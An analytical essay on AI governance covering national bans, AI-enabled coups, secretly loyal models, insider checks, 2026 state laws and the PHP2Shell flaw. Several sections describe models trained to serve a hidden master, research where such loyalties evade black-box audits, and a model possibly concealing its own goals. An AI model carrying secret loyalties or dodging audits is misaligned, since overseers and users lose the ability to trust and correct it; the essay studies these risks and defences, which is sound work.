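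A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue. The United States could slow some of them by denying them chips, but it could not stop China from training models on the chips it already has. It might then lose its lead without preventing superintelligence. Supporters of a ban could reply that some country has to stop first, and that a country is in a better position to ask others to stop once it has stopped its own companies.

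Britain has proposed a less demanding international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover the countries that matter most.

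The compact is still a proposal, and countries can easily agree that humans should control AI while disagreeing about who may inspect their data centres. It could lead to something stronger if members agreed on what to report and who should check it. The nuclear system also developed slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and inspectors gained much broader powers only in the late 1990s, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them.

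## What if the people in control of AGI are the danger?

Every restriction on AGI leaves somebody with access, and the fewer people have it, the more power each holds. Secure weights, vetted customers and chip controls may keep AGI from terrorists, but they do very little to stop a chief executive or president from using it to seize power. The best protection is probably an arrangement in which nobody can train, alter or command the most capable systems alone. By December 2026, companies and governments had built only parts of such an arrangement.

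*The Need for Human Friendliness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, imagines that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute builds the first AGI and proves it safe. A year and a half later, the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, rules everyone as "god-emperor". The post uses Yudkowsky only as the most familiar example, and puts the chance of something like this at about 15% if the institute succeeds. The author takes it as certain that nobody can see into another person's mind, then guesses a 50% chance that the builder is selfish, an 80% chance that looking altruistic would win more support, and a 50% chance that the builder could act the part. These multiply to 20%. The author admits to having probably picked the numbers to justify the 15%, so the reasoning is more useful than the estimate.

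Solving alignment would not remove this danger or other kinds of misuse. The post suggests using better lie detectors, organising a large team whose members check each other's work, or recording the researchers constantly and having a hundred volunteers review the recordings. Inspecting the finished code would not be enough, because talented programmers could hide something in it or change it just before launch. One commenter added that an AGI would have learned much of what it values, so inspectors could not just look up its goals in the code. Another warned that so much openness might prompt the government to intervene, which could merely change who was in charge.

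### Why a coup might no longer need people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could seize a country with AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they were rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect others to be too.

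In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson uses a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a tenth of an army can defeat the rest. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the other soldiers side with them and the coup succeeds. But the new rulers still need people to work for them. In Ghana, a military government became so unpopular that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one.

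AI could remove both obstacles. A plotter would not have to persuade robot soldiers, and AI workers could replace strikers. In Forethought's example, nobody has to be planning a coup when an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.

Forethought describes other ways to gain control of an automated army. Someone might make the army's AI systems secretly loyal to them, or hack many of the systems at once. A company or head of state with far better AI than anyone else might also design and build weapons in secret, because the work would no longer require thousands of people who could reveal it.

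An "executive coup" needs much less new technology. A head of state removes the checks on his power one by one, filling the courts and the legislature with supporters, as happened in Venezuela. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that democracies now erode this way more often than through classic coups. AI could supply obedient officials, cheap surveillance and excellent political advice, and let a government prosecute its opponents for every minor offence it now lacks the staff to pursue. This seems the most plausible route, since a leader could take it long before robots replaced soldiers.

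### Models with a hidden master

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that someone has intentionally made to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without telling its users or auditors. Forethought worries most about a chief executive who has replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI systems. The executive could tell those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could make its successors loyal too, until loyal models were running government departments and weapons.

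Nobody has publicly shown that a developer has built a secret loyalty into a model. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, and the behaviour was easy to notice, but it shows that a widely used model can favour one person's opinions without its developer announcing it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, researchers trained small models to favour one politician in certain situations. Auditors who could only converse with the models mostly failed to detect this, while checks of the training data detected it much more reliably.

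*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have an advantage because a secret loyalty always has a beneficiary. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* expands this into several reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Investigators can test a model for loyalty to particular people, and there are only about 25 high-priority suspects, or perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if they include every insider with access to training. They can also tamper with a model themselves and study the traces this leaves. The plotter has to give instructions to somebody or something, which creates a record. Every AI company can lock out a plotter who has been caught, whereas an accidental flaw may return in the next training run.

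These are good reasons for optimism about the risk from a dishonest engineer, but they apply less to the engineer's boss. A chief executive may be able to delete the records or choose the investigators, and a president who gets caught may be able to stay in office.

### Who is best placed to try?

Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most dangerous. Company leaders already have access to the best models, but they would have to hide what they were doing for years. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that someone might test an old copy of a model with a new method five years later and discover that it was secretly loyal to them. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems, and military contractors would check their designs, so a company that controlled a general-purpose model would not automatically control the weapons.

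A head of state can act openly. The US president, for example, could claim that military AI should obey presidential orders because the president is already commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks the danger is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, where leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power.

Davidson guesses a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, a figure he calls "very made up". He assumes that a coup requires roughly two uncertain steps, each with a 40% chance, but multiplying them gives 16%. He also wonders whether he should add the company route to the presidential one. If each independently had a 16% chance, the same reasoning would give a total of 29%, almost three times his estimate. His estimate is better evidence that a well-informed person takes the risk seriously than of how large the risk is.

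### Reasons for doubt

Forethought published this argument in April 2025. It assumes AI far more capable than the models of that time, and most of the military routes also assume that armies will give that AI control of their weapons. Models have improved greatly since then, but no army has replaced most of its soldiers with robots. Armies also have reasons to be careful, because they worry about spies and sabotage.

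Exclusive access may not last either. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that rivals, and eventually open models, will soon match any new hacking ability. Open-weight models have recently trailed by only a few months, though that could be a very large lead if AI were speeding up its own development. Rapid spread creates another danger, because smaller groups could then disrupt a government at a critical moment.

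Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that plotters would have to worry that their own AI might betray them. If a company can train a model to hide its loyalty to the chief executive, the model might also be hiding goals of its own. A comfortable executive might not accept even a one-in-20 chance of that. Davidson replied that the company could keep its best tests secret from the model, and that a company willing to release the model anyway had presumably already accepted the risk. He conceded that a plotter would need to deploy the model in the armed forces faster than was prudent. Fear of misalignment probably deters plotters, though it works best on those who take misalignment seriously.

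*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that concentrated power is not enough to establish a catastrophe, because one must also explain why the means of correcting it fail. Forethought explains well why strikes and disobedient soldiers might fail, but says less about why courts, rival companies and foreign governments would all fail at the same time.

Warnings about coups could also make a coup more likely. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, the report's announcement on LessWrong, a reader suggested that leaders who believed the warning might install their allies at the AI companies. One reply was that such allies often turn on each other, which is true but might not stop leaders from trying. This is a good reason to favour rules that bind whoever is in office over attempts to put trustworthy people in charge.

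### Malevolent people and power

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) discuss people who might do great harm if they controlled advanced technology. The research they draw on focuses on four traits: narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism (pleasure in others' suffering). Dictators with several of these traits contributed to some of the worst catastrophes in history.

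Such people may be more common among leaders than in the general population, because they want power more than most people do and because ruthlessness can help them get it. Suppose 2% of people have these traits to a dangerous degree and are five times as likely as others to become leaders. They would then make up about 9% of leaders. With five people each running a leading AI project, there would be a 38% chance that at least one was from this group.

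Those numbers are invented, and the real evidence is uneven. Psychologists have studied the traits extensively and found that they are associated with harmful behaviour. The link to political catastrophe rests much more on famous cases such as Hitler and Stalin. Writers chose these men because of what they did, and nobody could test their personalities. We can't tell from such cases how many equally ruthless leaders did little damage, or how often leaders without these traits caused disasters. There is also little direct evidence about the people who run AI companies.

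Identifying dangerous people in advance would be difficult. *What is malevolence?* points out that malevolent traits come in degrees and can coexist with moral convictions, so a dangerous leader may sincerely believe in a good cause. Althaus and Baumann want better ways to measure these traits, according to *Risks from malevolent actors* by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. But a skilled manipulator has good reason to cheat on a personality test, and a wrong result could ruin an innocent person's career. 80,000 Hours knows of fewer promising ways to work on this problem than on its top priorities. Limits on what any leader can do are more dependable, since they don't require anyone to judge the leader's character.

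### Checks on insiders and what they assume

Requiring approval from several people helps protect weights from theft, and the same requirement could cover changes to a model's training and the use of versions without safeguards. Forethought would apply the idea to autonomous weapons. Either each officer would command only a few of them, or a large force would need approval from several senior people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. These safeguards depend on the approvers being free to refuse. If each of three approvers has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that all three give in is 0.8% if they decide independently, but it could be close to 20% if one person can dismiss them all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* similarly concludes that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering it.

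Records can expose a plot if insiders cannot erase them. A developer can log every use of its internal models and keep copies with an outside body. It can also calculate a digital fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and store it in several places. If anyone later changed the weights, they would no longer match the stored fingerprint. But the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that someone had trained into the model beforehand. Logs help only if somebody with the power to act reads them.

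Forethought also wants developers to train models to refuse illegal orders, including orders from the developer itself, and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty. But a model may not recognise a plot when each request looks like ordinary lobbying or programming. Insiders may also have a "helpful-only" version that refuses nothing. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* proposed never making such versions. The reply was that companies could perhaps create them only for particular tests and then delete them.

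A rule that AI must obey the law also has drawbacks. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. If California declared independence, an automated army's training would already have determined which side it took. Davidson admitted that even a careful version of the rule might make countries too hard to change. He suggested that models could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, but a model would then have to decide what good faith means. The rule is also weakest against an executive coup, because a leader who controls the legislature can change the law first. Forethought therefore proposes a separate rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests.

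Sharing access with other institutions prevents one group from having abilities that nobody else can match. Forethought would show dangerous capabilities to auditors, government safety institutes and legislators from all major parties, but keep the most dangerous ones from the public. This assumes each institution can keep its access secure, but even with some risk of leaks, a few independent institutions with access are probably much safer than one.

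Whistleblowers can reveal what the other checks miss. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative to speak for employees who want to stay anonymous. The law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. But whistleblowing requires human employees who know what is going on, and a company that automates its research may have very few. Forethought wants AI systems to report wrongdoing too, which would work only if the plotters had not tampered with them.

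### Inspectors and state laws in 2026

Outside inspectors gained much better access in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of the evaluator METR now had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

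Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, which is a little generous because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there by agreement with the company. Six people are also far fewer than the ten thousand outside researchers Kokotajlo wanted. Forethought says that auditors looking for a secret loyalty should have full access to the training data and the inside of the model, and ideally to the code and its history. The scope agreed with the company could leave out what they need. Still, outsiders in the building would make it harder for an executive to misuse a model, especially if their reports had to mention any access the company refused.

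State laws create some duties that companies can't cancel. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* in the trade publication The Paypers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

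The Illinois audits and California's whistleblower protections are the most useful of these against a dangerous chief executive, because the other duties rely mainly on the company to report on itself. A fine of $1 million would hardly deter someone trying to take over a country. The laws apply to developers, so they do nothing to restrain a president or a general.

### One project or several?

Some Americans want the government to merge AGI development into a single national project. This could reduce racing, free more money for safety and improve protection against foreign spies. But Forethought advises against it unless other dangers make it necessary. Nobody outside the project would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, no competitors would push it to share access, and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier.

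Several projects can check each other. Davidson told AXRP that one company's model could control a military robot while another company's model had the power to shut it down. But competition without such checks could increase the risk of a coup. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of producing a secretly loyal model, and that one such model would be enough for a coup. With one project, the risk is 10%. With two independent projects, there is an 18% chance that exactly one is compromised and a 1% chance that both are, so the risk without checks is 19%. If each project's checks catch 80% of the cases in which only the other is compromised, the risk falls to 4.6%. Adding the second project reduces the risk only if the checks catch more than half of those cases.

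The projects also need to be about equally capable, or the weaker one will miss what the stronger one has hidden. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* says one company is more likely than not to pull ahead of all the others. Davidson thinks a carefully designed national project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when companies faced very few constraints, but that several well-regulated projects would be safer still.

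Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project safer if it happens, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Under the proposal, Congress would create a board of technical experts that could block the training of a new model or an expansion of its permissions. Technical staff would send reports every quarter or so, whenever the computing power used in training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Either the technical staff or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. A team separate from the people managing the risk would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and another team would prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

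Urgent warnings about the project could go through a system like CRITIC, which the United States uses for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such alerts took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Because warnings about the project might be about the president, they would have to reach Congress and the courts just as quickly.

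## Is it better to restrict access or to prepare for misuse?

Preparation is usually the better long-term choice against software attacks, because defenders can repair flaws for good while most restrictions delay misuse by only months. Restriction matters more against engineered pandemics, because the defences are slow to build and a single attack could kill millions. Preparation also has a political advantage, since better software and vaccine factories protect people without giving anyone more control over AI.

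### Toner's case for adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) accepts that AI could soon make very harmful attacks easier and that some people will attempt them. She rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

Toner argues that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly. A government can watch the leading projects by looking for the largest computing clusters, but to stop terrorists from getting help with smallpox, it has to keep one fixed ability away from them while that ability becomes cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective, and inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land,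 because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the period when only the leading models have a given ability, to prepare for that ability's spread. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while. Better forecasts also help, because defenders can start earlier. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens.

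Toner expected open equivalents to follow after "months or years", and the recent lag of roughly three to seven months is at the short end of that range. Such a short lag supports her doubts about permanent restriction but leaves less time for the preparation she recommends. She concedes that the lag may be too short to prepare adequately, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She doesn't extend the argument to loss of control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

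Those who want to restrict access and those who want to prepare for misuse may disagree less than it seems. Toner finds that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, only want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt.

### The case for resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that restriction depends on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could leave a country exposed if it had no other defences. They also expect restrictions to escalate, extending from open models to hosted ones and perhaps leading to a requirement that governments approve every release.

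The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The case is a good warning about overreach, but encryption mostly protects its users, whereas a model that can design a virus is much less useful to potential victims.

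Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limits on developing and spreading AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that these limits also block beneficial uses. Society can adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, or remedying the damage. If an extortionist planned a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, police might arrest them beforehand, a software fix might block the attack, or backups might restore the patient records afterwards.

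Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find satisfying. This explanation is plausible, but it counts against their plan, because governments whose agencies are slow to cooperate may not finish preparing within a few months.

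### When one attack is enough

Some attacks may have no affordable defence. Suppose people attempt 200 attacks and defences stop each one with 99% probability. On average, two will succeed. Society has coped well if each success shuts down one company's computers for a week, but if each would start a pandemic, there is an 87% chance of at least one.

People usually adapt to a new technology by fixing problems after accidents and crimes expose them. That is a reasonable way to improve hospital software, but not to learn how to defend against engineered viruses. Restricting access is therefore more valuable where the first successful attack could be catastrophic, even if it only delays that attack.

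### Longer delays or faster repairs?

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a new hacking ability becomes widely available after eight months, but defenders need twelve months to repair most systems, leaving four months of exposure. To compare restricting access with preparing for misuse, imagine 12,000 clinics that install repairs at a steady rate, and count each month that one clinic is vulnerable as one clinic-month.

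| | Ability spreads after | Repairs finish after | Clinics still vulnerable when it spreads | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 months | 12 months | 4,000 | 8,000 clinic-months |
| Two more months of delay | 10 months | 12 months | 2,000 | 2,000 clinic-months |
| Repairs two months faster | 8 months | 10 months | 2,400 | 2,400 clinic-months |

Either change halves the period of exposure, and cuts total exposure by at least 70% because fewer clinics are vulnerable and each is vulnerable for less time. The extra delay reduces the total slightly more here. But developers would have to achieve that delay again for every new ability, whereas a clinic that has learned to install repairs quickly will also be faster next time.

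Faster repairs also protect against attackers who don't need the public model. If a state develops the same ability after three months, the clinics are exposed to it for nine months. Faster repairs would cut that to seven months, while delaying the public release would not shorten it. If 1,000 clinics never install the repair, a delay only postpones the attacks on them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

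On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let a stranger run commands on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. But nobody knew how to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and work on a repair kept stalling.

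On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. Calif was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit PHP under an OpenAI programme (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, as did another firm, Wiz, two weeks later. OpenAI said that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). A person had noticed the problem first, but AI-assisted research revealed how dangerous it was.

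The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The people involved kept the flaws secret for ten weeks while they prepared the repair and got it to the largest web hosts. Two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user had not known of any restrictions.

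Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, which helped others work on attacks of their own, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The next morning Chainguard, a firm that had received the fix in advance, published software containing it, so attackers could study the fix before most defenders could install it. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. The PHP Foundation brought its own release forward by a day.

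The fixes could reach only some of the vulnerable servers. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched. The first fix was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the developers had to correct it in November, along with other critical flaws.

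Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, days before the patches were released, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By 22 October there had been millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses sending attack requests over five days, and half of those addresses sent only one. No public attack program worked reliably against a standard PHP installation.

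More skilled attackers had more success. On 28 October, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) recorded two successful attacks on GreyNoise's decoy servers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported the same day that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both the coordinated secrecy and luck with preventing a wave of mass attacks, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The response was itself disruptive, since organisations took hundreds of websites offline and Japanese banks suspended services. In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks is weak evidence that it did, because the early fixes and shutdowns may have prevented them.

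On balance, the ten weeks gave useful time to large hosts that had staff to install the fix, but did little for the owner of a forgotten server, who would have needed somebody to replace the software.

### Should defenders have AI that can attack?

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who can repair the software. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic, because defenders have already adapted to tools that find flaws at superhuman scale, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone could download fuzzers, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems and money for the work. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

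A weakness of the comparison is that AI can now help both to find faults and to turn them into attacks. A fuzzer can find a fault, but a skilled person usually has to do the rest. The PHP problem went unrepaired for two years partly because nobody had turned it into an attack.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) predicts that attackers will gain more because AI makes failed attempts cheap. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and earns a criminal $10,000. If each attempt requires $500 of a specialist's time, the criminal spends $500,000 to earn $10,000 and will look for richer targets. At $2 an attempt, the same 1,000 attempts cost $2,000. Small organisations that were not worth attacking before then become profitable targets, and they are often the slowest to fix security flaws.

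Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to develop AI that can attack, to see which flaws criminals are likely to exploit. The attacking agents would stay inside isolated, audited copies of real systems. Developers would use what the agents learned to train separate tools for detecting and repairing flaws, and release only those tools widely.

Critics can reply that this creates another dangerous model for someone to steal. Zhuo and colleagues admit that keeping such abilities in responsible hands would be a significant challenge. Their separation between attack and defence is also imperfect, since a tool that explains a flaw to a product's maker could also explain it to a criminal.

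The PHP case supports both restricting access and preparing for misuse. A working attack finally made the repair a priority, but the leaked video of that attack helped outsiders try to copy it. Defenders need to know whether a flaw is exploitable, and software maintainers have the best claim to the tools for finding out. Maintainers also need help handling the results. Since July, the PHP team had worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, and a person still worked on every patch.

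### Defences against biological attacks

Toner and the Knight essay both recommend stricter screening of DNA orders. Many companies that make DNA compare orders with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This is cheap compared with a pandemic, although experts have to review suspicious orders. Screening is useful because it applies whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none. But not every supplier screens, many countries don't require it, and a list of known dangers may miss a new one. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, so the check has to happen in the machine instead of at the supplier.

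Disease surveillance cannot prevent an attack, but it can make the outbreak smaller if officials act on the warning. If infections double every three days, detecting them nine days sooner lets officials respond when there are an eighth as many. Testing sewage can reveal a disease before many people see a doctor. However, most routine tests look for particular known pathogens, and broader genetic sequencing costs more.

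Protective equipment works against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified. Buying a $30 reusable respirator for each of 10 million essential workers would cost $300 million, not counting storage, fitting and replacement filters. A rich country can afford that, but governments tend to neglect stockpiles between emergencies. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

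Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first Western regulators authorised a vaccine that December, after governments had committed billions of dollars. Eleven months was exceptionally fast, but still longer than the recent lag between closed and open models. Vaccine developers also can't finish a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but it could not stockpile vaccines against every possible threat. Toner therefore suggests investing in drugs that work against many viruses, a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can expand production quickly. She offers these only as examples, since she is not a biosecurity expert.

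### When the two approaches help each other

Restriction and preparation reinforce each other most clearly against biological attacks. In the earlier example, 200 attempts against defences that stop 99% of them gave an 87% chance of at least one success. Restrictions that cut the attempts to 20 would lower that chance to 18%, and improving the defences to stop 99.9% of attempts would lower it by about as much. Doing both would lower it to 2%. The main defenders, such as vaccine developers and public health agencies, are few enough for an AI company to vet, so restrictions need not stop them from preparing.

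Restricting access and preparing for misuse work well together for widely used software with active maintainers. Early access through programmes such as Project Glasswing lets these maintainers look for flaws first.

Restricting access and preparing for misuse conflict when the defenders are numerous and hard to identify, as with small clinics that run their own unusual software. A filter that stops a criminal from examining such software may also stop a clinic's only technician, so restricting access for longer could also delay repairs.

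Restricting public access achieves very little against a state that has its own advanced AI, while respirators and early detection work equally well against a virus whoever made it.
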